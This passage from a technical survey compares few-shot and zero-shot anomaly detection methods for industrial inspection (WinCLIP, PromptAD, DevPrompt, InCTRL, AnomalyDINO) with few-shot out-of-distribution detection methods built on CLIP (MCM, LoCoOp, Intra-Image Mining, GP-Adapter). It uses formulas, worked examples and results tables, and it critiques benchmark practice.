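Both methods fail when the same defect occurs on many products. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "Doppelgänger assumption" for the idea that normal structures recur across samples while abnormal ones do not. Consistent anomalies violate this assumption because they recur in similar form and so become one another's nearest neighbours.

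Suppose MuSc averages distances over K = 30 images and a worn mould leaves an identical chip in several bottles of the batch. If r other bottles have the chip, r of the 30 distances are close to zero. The chip's score falls to 83% of its full value when r is 5, to half when r is 15 and to almost nothing when r is 30. The same happens with a rare but acceptable variant, so frequency alone is not enough to distinguish it from a common defect. If only five other bottles come from a second, good mould, their distinctive seam will score as high as a chip that occurs equally often.

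MVTec AD tests this assumption only weakly, because it has only about 17 images of each type of defect and handmade defects are unlikely to be identical. A factory with one defective product in a thousand would usually satisfy the assumption much better than MVTec AD does. But a worn mould or a misaligned tool produces the same fault repeatedly, and a method that relies on defects being rare becomes less sensitive to such a fault as it becomes more common.

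One of two remedies researchers have tried is CoDeGraph, a 2025 method by Gia and Ahn. According to the brain MRI paper, it looks for groups of images that share the same unusual pattern and removes the suspicious patches from the comparison. Repeated defects then get high scores again, but a small group of good bottles from a second mould might look just as suspicious.

Lendering and colleagues instead fit one principal component model, as used in SubspaceAD, to all the unlabelled test patches of a product. They argue that the main components describe what normal patches share, so rare and unrelated defects fit poorly, whereas in a memory bank defects can match other defects. They describe MuSc as still sensitive to products with many defects. But their argument also requires defects to be rare and unrelated. A chip that appears on a third of the bottles adds variance in a consistent direction,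 and a model that keeps 99% of the variance may include that direction as part of normal appearance.

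## Adding knowledge from text and from other products

A system trained on four photographs of good bottles cannot determine whether the factory accepts small air bubbles in the glass if none of the four has one. It will give the next bottle with a bubble a high anomaly score even if the factory would accept it. A batch of test images doesn't resolve this, because a harmless variant can be as rare as a defect. Some researchers therefore add knowledge from text, which can describe how a good product differs from a damaged one, or from labelled images of other products, which can show how defects usually differ from normal surfaces.

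Jeong, Zou and colleagues (2023) argue in *WinCLIP* that language may matter even more when images are scarce, because "normal" and "anomalous" depend on context. For example, a hole is a defect in ordinary cloth but intentional in distressed clothing. A system could also use text to look for bad soldering on a circuit board while ignoring minor scratches in the background.

### Turning words into an anomaly score

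WinCLIP compares CLIP's image and text features. It needs the product's name but no further training.

1. Write seven phrases for a good product, such as "flawless bottle", and four for a damaged one, such as "bottle with defect".
2. Put each phrase into 22 templates, such as "a blurry photo of the …". This gives 154 prompts for good bottles and 88 for damaged ones.
3. Average the text features within each group to get one "normal" vector and one "damaged" vector.
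4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each of these, written sₙ and sₐ, and convert the two into a score:

$$a_{\text{text}}(x) = \frac{\exp(s_a/\tau)}{\exp(s_n/\tau)+\exp(s_a/\tau)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(s_a-s_n)/\tau\big)}$$

The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how sensitive the score is to small differences between the similarities. With τ = 0.01, for example, similarities of 0.24 to "normal" and 0.25 to "damaged" give a score of 0.73. If the second similarity rises to 0.27, the score rises to 0.95. Only the difference matters, so an image's resemblance to bottles in general does not affect its score.

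The second group of prompts was essential. When Jeong and colleagues scored images only by their dissimilarity to a "normal" prompt, AUROC on MVTec AD was 34.2%, worse than chance. Adding one "anomalous" prompt raised it to 74.0%, the list of phrases to 89.8%, the templates to 90.8%, and averaging over several crops of the image to 91.8%. WinCLIP used no normal images, yet its 91.8% is higher than PatchCore's 88.8% with four. On VisA, WinCLIP scored 78.1%.

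### Windows and reference images

CLIP is trained to match text with whole images, so its patch features may not match text. When Jeong and colleagues applied the text score directly to patches, pixel-level AUROC was only 22.4%. WinCLIP instead passes small windows through the encoder one at a time and takes the summary vector of each. A 240 × 240 pixel image has 15 × 15 patches, and the windows measure 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 patches. WinCLIP drops all patches outside the window before encoding, which is much faster than enlarging each window into a separate image.

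Several windows cover each location, and WinCLIP combines their scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so a high anomaly score from one window has little effect if an overlapping window looks normal. The method combines the scores from the two window sizes and the whole image in the same way. Pixel-level AUROC on MVTec AD was 85.1%, compared with 81.5% without harmonic averaging.

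The few-shot version, WinCLIP+, adds a comparison with normal images. It stores three memory banks, one for each window size and one for ordinary patch features, and gives each location half the cosine distance to its nearest stored feature. Averaging the three maps gives a visual map M, and the image score combines its highest value with the text score:

$$s(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(a_{\text{text}}(x) + \max_{u} M_u(x)\Big)$$

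Jeong and colleagues also tested the two halves separately on MVTec AD. The table gives image AUROC in per cent.

| Score | 1 normal image | 2 images | 4 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with normal images alone | 87.9 | 91.0 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Text alone | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Both | 93.1 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 96.3 |

Because the encoder is the same throughout, this is the cleanest measurement of what text adds. Text adds 5.2 points with one normal image and 1.8 with eight, which would be expected if it mainly supplies knowledge that the images lack.

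### Learning the prompts

*PromptAD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) learns prompts from the normal images, because writing them by hand takes effort and nobody knows in advance which wording suits a product. A prompt for a good bottle is four learned vectors followed by the word "bottle". The encoders stay frozen.

Learning of this kind needs examples to contrast with the normal images, and there are no images of defects. PromptAD creates the contrast in text by adding endings such as "with crack" to the normal prompt. It also learns four endings of its own, and an extra loss keeps their average close to the average of the written ones. With z for the feature of a normal image, wₙ for the normal prompt and W for the set of anomaly prompts, the main training loss is

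$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\langle z,w_n\rangle/\tau)}{\exp(\langle z,w_n\rangle/\tau)+\sum_{w\in W}\exp(\langle z,w\rangle/\tau)}$$

Minimising the first loss pulls the normal prompt towards the normal images and pushes the anomaly prompts away from them. The second loss, max(0, d(z, wₙ) − d(z, wₐ)), is positive only when a normal image z lies closer to the average anomaly prompt wₐ than to the normal prompt wₙ, where d is Euclidean distance.

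With one normal image and no visual comparison, prompts learned without the endings scored 81.5% on MVTec AD. Adding the endings raised this to 90.4%, and adding the second loss raised it to 91.3%. Hand-written prompts with the same encoder scored 90.5% without any normal images, so learning the prompts gained less than a point on MVTec AD. On VisA, it gained 6 points, from 77.2% to 83.2%.

PromptAD also compares patches with a memory bank, and combines the two scores as

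$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1/\max_u M_u(x) + 1/a_{\text{text}}(x)}$$

This raised the one-image results to 94.6% on MVTec AD and 86.9% on VisA. However, PromptAD's rule could give a low score to a defect that only the text score detects. A text score of 0.9 and a visual score of 0.1 combine to 0.09, whereas two scores of 0.5 combine to 0.25. WinCLIP's average would give 0.5 in both cases.

### DevPrompt

Poudineh and Lalonde (2026), in *DevPrompt*, extend PromptAD with a statistical score for individual patches, using one normal image per product. They argue that normal and defective patches often have overlapping similarities to the prompts, so the raw similarity s(p) of a patch is a poor score. They model the similarities of normal patches as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and measure how far each patch deviates from it:

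$$d(p) = \frac{|s(p)-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

The image's deviation D(x) is the mean of d(p) over a fixed percentage of patches, those that deviate most. With y = 0 for a normal image and y = 1 for an anomalous one, the deviation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dev}} = (1-y)\,|D(x)| + y\max\big(0,\ a-D(x)\big)$$

where a = 5. The first term pulls normal images towards zero deviation, and the second pushes anomalous images at least five standard deviations away.

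The paper leaves unclear how this method sets μ and σ. In the text, they come from random samples of a standard Gaussian, which makes them about 0 and 1, but in the algorithm they are estimated from the normal patches. Suppose normal similarities average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A patch with a similarity of 0.22 then deviates by 4 under the algorithm, but by only about 0.22 under the text. Under the text, a deviation could never reach 5, because a cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

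The second problem is that training uses no anomalous images, so the term with y = 1 is always zero and changing a should make no difference. Yet Poudineh and Lalonde report that pixel-level AUROC on one VisA snack rose from 94.4% with a = 1 to 95.6% with a = 5. Either the description omits part of the training or the results vary between runs.

The accuracy gains are also too small to support the design. DevPrompt's pixel-level AUROC, averaged over products, was 95.5% on MVTec AD and 96.1% on VisA. When Poudineh and Lalonde ran PromptAD themselves, it scored 95.3% and 96.2%. Li and colleagues had reported 95.9% and 96.7% for PromptAD, higher than DevPrompt on both datasets. Poudineh and Lalonde did not measure how well DevPrompt classifies whole images as defective or normal.

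### Learning from defects on other products

Zhu and Pang (2024) argue in *Toward Generalist Anomaly Detection via In-context Residual Learning with Few-shot Sample Prompts* that hand-written prompts about defects do not carry over well to other kinds of anomaly. Their method, InCTRL, trains on a separate dataset of normal and anomalous images to learn how anomalous images differ from normal ones. Glass and leather have few features in common, but a scratch may produce similar differences, called residuals, once the features normal for each product are subtracted. A network that learns to recognise these residuals could then work on a product it was not trained on.

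1. Compare the test image's patches with those of the few normal images to get a map M of patch residuals.
2. Compare the images as wholes, and let a small network turn this second residual into a score.
3. Add that score and information from text prompts to the map.
4. Let another network score the enriched map, and combine the result with the largest patch residual, max(M).

Training adjusts these networks to separate normal from anomalous images. The engineer can then apply them to a new product by supplying only a few normal images, without further training.

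Zhu and Pang tested InCTRL on nine datasets: five of industrial defects, two of medical images and two of everyday objects or digits (*Supplementary Materials*, 2024). In two few-shot settings, its AUROC ranged from about 64% on the hardest test to about 98% on the easiest. What the networks learn about residuals therefore helps on some new products and images, but not reliably on all. *InCTRLv2* (2026) extends the approach to locating defects.

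Xiao, in *Hunting Normality from Query Sample via Residual Learning for Generalist Anomaly Detection*, points out that a subtle defect may leave a small residual, while a good product may leave a large one if normal products vary widely. Training on other products cannot teach the detector how much the product being inspected varies. Another response, used in *Normal-Abnormal Guided Generalist Anomaly Detection*, is to give the detector examples of defects as references alongside the normal images, on the grounds that factories often have some.

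### What "few-shot" leaves out

The number k includes only normal images of the product under test, but the methods also depend on other data. The table lists that data beside each method's image AUROC (in per cent) with one normal image.

| Method | Other data and knowledge | MVTec AD | VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinCLIP+ | CLIP's 400 million image–text pairs; product names and general phrases for damage | 93.1 | 83.8 |
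| PromptAD | The same, plus phrases based on each benchmark's defect labels | 94.6 | 86.9 |
| APRIL-GAN | CLIP; training on VisA for tests on MVTec AD, and the reverse | 92.0 | 91.2 |
| InCTRL | Normal and anomalous images from another dataset; text prompts | – | – |
| AnomalyDINO | DINOv2's unlabelled training images | 96.6 | 87.4 |
| GATE-AD | DINOv3's unlabelled training images | 97.1 | 93.5 |

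All these methods borrow an encoder. Any factory can get one trained on general photographs, and it contains no list of likely defects. PromptAD's written endings for bottles, however, include "with large breakage", "with small breakage" and "with contamination", which come from the defect types in MVTec AD's test set. An engineer with a new product would have to guess which defects to list.

Li and colleagues tested PromptAD's text score without any written endings, including general ones such as "with flaw". AUROC fell from 91.3% to 87.6% on MVTec AD and from 83.2% to 78.8% on VisA. This shows that the wording matters, but not how much of the loss comes from the benchmark's labels. Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of specific phrases alone for WinCLIP on VisA and found that adding them raised average AUROC by only 0.8 points. The general phrases may therefore account for most of the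 benefit.

Training on another benchmark gives a larger and less visible advantage. APRIL-GAN scored lower than WinCLIP+ on MVTec AD but 7.4 points higher on VisA. Such a method needs labelled defects from older products, so a factory opening its first line could not use it. Damm and colleagues call this kind of training "meta-training" and separate methods that use it from those that tune a model only on the product's own few images and those that train nothing. Comparing detectors within these groups is fairer than comparing them by k alone.

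### Do detectors still need text?

AnomalyDINO scored higher than WinCLIP+ and PromptAD on both datasets with one image, which challenges the claim that a few images must be supplemented with text. Damm and colleagues argue that people can do this inspection task by eye, without a description of the product or its possible defects. However, a person inspecting a bottle already knows a lot about glass and what bottles are for, so the comparison with people does not settle whether images alone are enough for a machine.

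In a broader comparison from 2026, Psiris and colleagues report that their vision-only GATE-AD, given one normal image, beat all four CLIP-based methods they list by at least 2.5 points on MVTec AD and 2.3 on VisA. They attribute the weakness of such methods to a mismatch in scale, since CLIP learns from descriptions of whole images, while industrial defects are small and local. WinCLIP's failure with ordinary patch features supports this explanation. WinCLIP+ was also slower, taking 392 milliseconds per image on the same graphics processor, compared with 118 for GATE-AD.

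But the accuracy comparison does not isolate the effect of text. Psiris and colleagues copied the CLIP-based results from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. WinCLIP and PromptAD use 240-pixel images, while GATE-AD uses 512-pixel images. The results show that better visual features can make up for the lack of text, but adding text to a detector with those features might still improve it.

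The comparison also has no PromptAD result for MPDD, a harder dataset of metal parts in varying positions. Li and colleagues reported 80.7% on MPDD with one image, which is between GATE-AD's scores with common settings and with settings chosen for that dataset. The evidence on MPDD does not clearly favour either side.

Supporters of text can argue that it should be tested on defects that depend on meaning, where it should help, rather than on scratches and stains. Damm and colleagues state that they do not aim to detect such semantic anomalies. The closest test is MVTec LOCO, a dataset that includes logical anomalies such as missing or misplaced parts. With one normal image, PromptAD scored 71.2%, WinCLIP+ 68.0% and PatchCore 64.9%; with four, they scored 73.5%, 71.3% and 68.7%. The two methods that use text did better than PatchCore, but all three performed poorly, and the comparison included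 no detector with DINOv2 features.

Text works less well on some individual defects. WinCLIP's text score missed a misplaced wire in a cable, missing print on a capsule and a missing capacitor on a circuit board. Jeong and colleagues concluded that detecting such defects requires a normal image for comparison, and WinCLIP+, which uses such images, reduced the problem. PromptAD located flipped metal nuts and misplaced transistors well, but still did poorly on swapped wires and missing transistors.

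These failures may be due as much to the prompts as to the idea of using text. The phrase "damaged cable" leaves out the fact that a good cable has three wires of different colours. A fairer test would use prompts that an engineer could write, describing the correct arrangement or stating which scratches are acceptable. The closest experiment is the one with specific phrases on VisA. Naming defects such as a missing part raised AUROC on one circuit board from 51.2% to 56.5%, which is still close to chance.

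## Few labelled images per class: recognising objects of unknown classes

A bottle line accepts one product, but many vision systems must accept several classes and tell them apart. For example, a recycling plant might sort bottles, cans and cartons using a system given four labelled images of each. The system must sort new items into these classes and flag anything else, such as a pipe. Small damage no longer matters, since a dented can is still a can. The classes are also easier to describe in text than defects are, because the word "can" describes a whole object.

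### Maximum concept matching

The standard starting point uses the class names and no images at all. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, put each name into the sentence "this is a photo of a …" and compute the cosine similarity s_c between the image's CLIP vector and the text vector of each class c. With C classes and temperature τ, the maximum concept matching (MCM) score is

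$$S(x) = \max_{c}\ \frac{\exp(s_c/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

A high score means that one class fits much better than the others, so the system flags images with low scores. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1. The table shows the scores for four items at the recycling plant, calculated from invented similarities.

| Item | Bottle | Can | Carton | Highest similarity | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
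| Can | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.350 |
| Aluminium bottle | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.347 |
| Plastic tub (unknown) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.337 |
| Pipe (unknown) | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.356 |

With three classes, the MCM score cannot fall below 0.333, so the values are close together, but only their order matters. The tub resembles all three classes about equally, so its MCM score is correctly lower than the can's, even though its highest similarity is greater. The pipe does not closely resemble any class, but it resembles a can more than a bottle or a carton, so MCM wrongly gives it the highest score of all. The aluminium bottle scores lower because it resembles two accepted classes.

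MCM therefore works if unknown objects behave like the tub. Ming and colleagues observed that they often do, and proved that under this condition the softmax gives a false-positive rate no higher than the highest similarity alone, provided that τ exceeds

$$T = \frac{\lambda\,(C-1)\,(\lambda_0+\delta-s_{(2)})}{C\lambda-1}$$

Here λ and λ₀ are the thresholds with and without softmax, s₍₂₎ is an unknown image's second-highest similarity, and δ bounds how far the remaining similarities fall below it on average. For 100 classes, they read λ ≈ 0.011 and the other values off their plots and obtained T ≈ 0.65, below their τ of 1. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in λ, since λ = 0.0105 would give T ≈ 1.25. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023) describes τ as a value to tune for each dataset, and finds that the highest similarity alone,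 which needs no tuning, works well once a model has trained on the known classes.

### What the usual benchmark measures

Most studies treat the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and take unknown images from four other datasets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Texture. Besides AUROC, they report FPR95 (the false-positive rate at 95% recall), which is the share of unknown-class images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of known-class images pass. In inspection terms, FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that the system misses at a 5% false-alarm rate.

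On this benchmark, MCM reached an average AUROC of 90.8% with an FPR95 of 42.7%, so it missed more than two in five unknown images. Without softmax, the figures were 83.6% and 69.1%. The task is much easier when the known classes are few or narrow. When the known classes were car models, MCM missed fewer than one unknown image in a thousand, but the unknown images in that test showed plants, scenery and textures.

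Ming and colleagues also replaced the text vectors with the average image vector of each class and used a Mahalanobis distance. AUROC on ImageNet fell to 73.1% with the same encoder. The image averages scored higher than MCM (99.6% against 98.4%) in a test where the known classes were birds and the unknown images showed other objects on the same backgrounds, such as a boat on water.

### Background patches as stand-ins for unknown classes

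A few labelled images can adapt the prompts to the task. CoOp, an earlier method for classification, learns prompts much as PromptAD does, but trains them so that each image matches its own class. This can make OOD detection worse. With one image per class, CoOp scored 90.0% under the MCM rule, less than MCM scored without any labelled images.

*LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to backgrounds. If the training images of dogs show grass, the learned prompt for "dog" may move towards grass, and a photograph of an empty lawn will then match the prompt. To prevent this, the method uses the grass in the training images as a negative example for "dog".

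1. Divide each training image into 14 × 14 patches. Take patch features from CLIP's last attention layer and pass them through its own projection into the text space. Unlike the ordinary patch features that failed in WinCLIP, these match text without further training.
2. Rank all 1,000 class names by their similarity to each patch. If the image's true class is not among the top 200, treat the patch as background.
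3. Train the prompts with CoOp's loss, and at the same time push each background patch towards equal similarity with every class name.

With H for the average entropy of the class probabilities over the background patches, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} - \lambda H, \qquad \lambda = 0.25$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, which is also when MCM gives its lowest score. The detector can then use patches at test time too. The GL-MCM score adds the highest softmax value of any single patch to the MCM score, so the detector can still accept a cluttered picture that contains a small known object.

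With one image per class, LoCoOp and GL-MCM together reached an AUROC of 92.1% and an FPR95 of 33.5%. With sixteen, they reached 93.5% and 28.7%. The exact choice of cut-off, 200 here, hardly mattered. Even a cut-off of 980, which leaves about one background patch per image, clearly outperformed CoOp.

The results for each dataset suggest what the model learns from the background patches. The three columns below give FPR95 in per cent under the GL-MCM rule.

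| Unknown images | No training images | CoOp, 16 per class | LoCoOp, 16 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 15.2 | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| SUN | 30.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Places | 38.9 | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| Texture | 57.9 | 43.1 | 42.3 |

Almost all of LoCoOp's gain over CoOp comes from SUN and Places, whose images are scenes much like the backgrounds of ordinary photographs. LoCoOp missed slightly more than CoOp did when the images showed objects, namely plants and animals. Background patches such as a piece of lawn appear to be good substitutes for scenes like parks, but poor ones for unfamiliar objects like flowers.

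### When a background patch misleads

LoCoOp treats any patch that the encoder does not match with the true class as showing something outside the known classes. This is wrong when, for example, a photograph labelled "dog" also shows a tennis ball, which is itself an ImageNet class. Training then pushes the ball's patches away from the prompt for "tennis ball". Background can also be evidence of the class. Miyai and colleagues suggest that grass helps to identify some dogs, which would explain why LoCoOp, with sixteen images per class, classified known images less accurately than CoOp (71.7% compared with 72.1%).

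Sometimes the patch shows part of the labelled object instead of background. *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that the extracted patches become less reliable as the model becomes less certain of the image's class. If CLIP does not recognise an unusual dog, it will not recognise patches of the dog either, and LoCoOp will train on them as examples of the unknown. Difficult images are therefore the most likely to supply wrong examples, and with one image per class there is no second image to correct the error.

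*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) therefore varies the number of patches. It gives each patch i a background score b_i and keeps the patches whose score exceeds

$$\theta = \bar b - \alpha\,(2p-1)\,\sigma_b$$

where b̄ and σ_b are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and p is the probability that the model assigns to the true class. If p is close to 1, the threshold falls below the mean and the method uses many patches. If p is close to 0, the threshold rises and it uses few.

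### Intra-Image Mining

A background patch can also be too easy an example of an unknown class. A system that can tell a dog from the sky may still confuse a dog with a wolf. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fang and Xue, 2026) looks for harder examples in the same image. It divides the image into 196 patches and uses the 50 most similar to the true class as examples of that class and the next 50 as examples of unknown classes. It leaves the other 96 out of the second group because the model would learn little from patches that don't resemble any class.

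The method learns one prompt for each known class and 300 negative prompts that stand for unknown content. Let A_c be the sum of exp(similarity/τ) between prompt c and its 50 best-matching patches, and B_c the same sum over the patches ranked 51 to 100 for the true class y. With U for the set of negative prompts, the two main losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pos}} = -\log\frac{A_y}{\sum_{c}A_c+\sum_{u\in U}A_u}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{u\in U}B_u}{\sum_{c}B_c+\sum_{u\in U}B_u}$$

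The first loss pulls the best patches towards the true class. The second pulls the next-best patches towards the negative prompts, whereas LoCoOp only spreads them evenly over the known classes. A third keeps the prompts different from one another. Chen and colleagues call the class prompts local prototypes because they are trained on patches alone.

These fixed numbers assume that the known object covers about a quarter of the picture. If a dog fills the frame, patches 51 to 100 also show the dog, but the method trains on them as unknown. If a bird covers only ten patches, the method treats forty patches of sky as part of the bird. Fifty was the best value Chen and colleagues tried, but they averaged over ImageNet photographs, in which the main object is usually large. With four images per class on a harder half of ImageNet, using all the remaining patches as negatives raised FPR95 from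 27.8% to 29.3%, so choosing harder patches helps modestly.

The scoring rule changes too. GL-MCM compares class names for each patch. The new rule also compares patches for each class name, by applying softmax over the patches. It averages the 50 highest values from each comparison and adds both averages, after scaling, to the MCM score. The second comparison raises the score of an image in which some patches match a class much better than others do. It adds little for a known object that fills the whole frame, because all its patches match about equally.

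With sixteen images per class, the complete method reached an AUROC of 95.3% and an FPR95 of 21.4%. Much of this performance depends on the scoring rule. When Chen and colleagues scored their trained prompts with GL-MCM, they got 92.1% and 32.9%, worse than the results Miyai and colleagues reported for LoCoOp with the same rule. Local prototypes may work better with a rule that uses many patches than with one that uses a single patch, but this result does not support the idea that they are better regardless of the rule.

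Chen and colleagues also split ImageNet into its first 500 classes, mostly natural, and its last 500, mostly manufactured. With four images per class, FPR95 was 6.1% on the first half and 27.8% on the second. They note that the names of manufactured objects lie closer together in CLIP's text space, with a mean similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.54. This is the same problem as with the aluminium bottle, on a larger scale. The unknown images may also contribute to the gap, since SUN and Places contain rooms and streets full of manufactured objects.

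### A Gaussian process for each class

*GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) uses one vector per image, so it makes no assumption about patches. It estimates how far a new image lies from the few labelled ones and how uncertain the prediction is as a result. It does this with a Gaussian process, which predicts a value at any point from the values at known points, along with a variance that grows with distance from them.

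For each class, the method assigns the value 1 to its labelled images and predicts the value at the new image z. With K for the matrix of similarities between the labelled images, k for their similarities to z, and σ² for a tiny noise term, the prediction and its variance are

$$\mu_c(z) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad v_c(z) = k(z,z)-\mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

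The similarity between two image vectors at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2θ²), where the length-scale θ sets how quickly it fades. A second process does the same with text prompts. The method combines the two predictions with weights of 0.15 for images and 0.85 for text, applies softmax over the classes and takes the highest value. It then multiplies that value by

$$1+\frac{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}+v_{\min}}$$

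where v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest variances over the classes. A can lies close to the labelled cans and far from the cartons, so its variances differ widely. If they run from 0.2 to 0.9, the factor is 1.64. A pipe lies far from everything, and variances from 0.8 to 0.9 give only 1.06. The factor could therefore correct the error that MCM made with the pipe.

The Gaussian process can learn little from very few images, however. Ignoring the noise term, one image per class gives an image prediction of m = exp(−d²/2θ²) and a variance of 1 − m², so for a given class the variance adds no information beyond the prediction. A single image also doesn't help to choose θ, since every value fits it equally well. Consistent with this, GP-Adapter performed about as well as MCM at one, two and four images per class and became consistently better at eight. Even then the text dominates, because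 combining the variances squares the weights, giving 0.02 for images and 0.72 for text.

The table collects the main results on ImageNet, averaged over the four unknown datasets.

| Method | Images per class | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 42.7 | 90.8 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 35.5 | 90.8 |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 33.5 | 92.1 |
| LoCoOp | 4 | 29.6 | 93.0 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 28.7 | 93.5 |
| Intra-Image Mining | 4 | 23.2 | 94.7 |
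| Intra-Image Mining | 16 | 21.4 | 95.3 |
| GP-Adapter | 16 | 36.0 | 92.1 |
| GP-Adapter with LoCoOp's prompts | 16 | 30.2 | 93.6 |

Saito and colleagues present the combination in the last row as an improvement on LoCoOp, which had an FPR95 of 33.4% and an AUROC of 92.9% in their tests. Miyai and colleagues reported better figures for LoCoOp with GL-MCM. Compared with those, the combination has the same AUROC and a slightly worse FPR95. The gain also depends on a cap on how well the process may fit its images. FPR95 was 33.1% without the cap and 33.4% with a stricter one, which is no real improvement on LoCoOp alone.

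### How much of the encoder to retrain

The methods above do not change CLIP's weights. *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether keeping the weights fixed is necessary, using image encoders without text. It compares four ways of training on 2 to 16 images per class: updating the whole network, training only a linear classifier on the encoder's output, inserting small trainable modules (adapters), and adding a few trainable vectors to the input of each layer (visual prompts). Each table cell gives FPR95 and AUROC on ImageNet, using an "energy" score that combines the classifier's outputs for all classes.

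| Training | 2 images | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 89.0 / 69.1 | 73.3 / 78.9 | 48.0 / 86.8 | 39.1 / 91.1 |
| Linear classifier | 50.1 / 87.6 | 39.7 / 89.9 | 34.6 / 91.2 | 34.4 / 91.7 |
| Adapters | 61.9 / 85.4 | 43.0 / 89.5 | 34.9 / 91.6 | 41.0 / 91.0 |
| Visual prompts | 46.9 / 87.1 | 48.9 / 87.4 | 40.9 / 89.9 | 39.9 / 90.2 |

With two images per class, updating the whole network lowered AUROC by 16 to 18 points. With the full training set, the difference nearly disappeared. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a loss of general knowledge, in which a network fitted to two photographs of each class loses distinctions it would need to detect a new class. Joining the original network's features to those of the trained network improved detection, which supports this explanation. No scoring rule was best throughout, so any ranking depends partly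 on the rule used.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, apply the same idea to CLIP. They add the original and adapted vectors on both sides and compare the sums:

$$(z_0+z_a)^{\top}(t_0+t_a) = z_0^{\top}t_0+z_0^{\top}t_a+z_a^{\top}t_0+z_a^{\top}t_a$$

where z stands for the image, t for the text, 0 for the original encoder and a for the adapted one. An unknown object that happens to fool the adapted model must also convince the original to get a high score. If adaptation has turned either vector by an angle δ, the total cannot exceed 4 cos(δ/2). The safeguard fails when both versions of the model make the same mistake.

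### Recognising the dataset instead of the class

All these results come from tests on the same few collections of unknown images, and a detector can do well on them without recognising unknown classes. Dong and colleagues note that the four datasets differ from ImageNet mainly in domain, meaning the general look of the images. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) notes that the datasets lack classes close in meaning to the known ones, and adds tests that include such classes.

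Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this can distort results for detectors that fit part of their score on examples of unknown images. Researchers normally test such a detector on other images from the same unknown dataset. That rules out memorised images, but the detector may have learned only what that dataset looks like. Lee and Kang therefore fitted each detector on all but one of the unknown datasets and tested it on the one left out. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

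| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, on a designated validation dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, on the dataset used for scoring | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary values | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
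| Weights for all image features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

The last detector looks nearly perfect on ImageNet, but it loses about three quarters of its gain on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it performs worse than a score that requires no fitting.

The loss depended mainly on whether the detector's inputs showed which known classes an image lay near. Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances to all classes in a fixed order and another the same distances sorted by size, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap between the two tests was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorting. If the unknown images in one dataset mostly lie near the dog classes, a detector given the fixed order can learn to treat closeness to dogs as a sign of an unknown class, which is useless for a dataset of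 buildings. The number of fitted parameters does not explain the loss, since raising it from 13 to about 540,000 with the same 13 inputs changed the result on new datasets by only 0.3 points.

For linear detectors, they derive the size of the gap. Let Δ be the shift from the average known image to the average image of the unknown dataset, measured in units of the normal variation, and φ the angle between Δ and the average shift of the other datasets. The loss in separation is

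$$\lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

For example, a shift of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees gives a separation of 2 on the familiar dataset (an AUROC of 92%) and 1 on a new one (an AUROC of 76%).

The finding weakens claims that rest on small margins, although it does not apply directly to MCM, LoCoOp, Intra-Image Mining or GP-Adapter, none of which trains on unknown images. Chen et al. and Saito et al. report the effect of their settings on the same four datasets that they use for the final comparison, and they adopt settings that scored best or nearly best there. In Lee and Kang's experiment, tuning a single constant on the scoring dataset added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. GP-Adapter's claimed lead of 0.7 points over LoCoOp is within that range. Intra-Image Mining's lead of 1.8 points over LoCoOp with sixteen images is a little outside it, but the method has more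 settings to tune.

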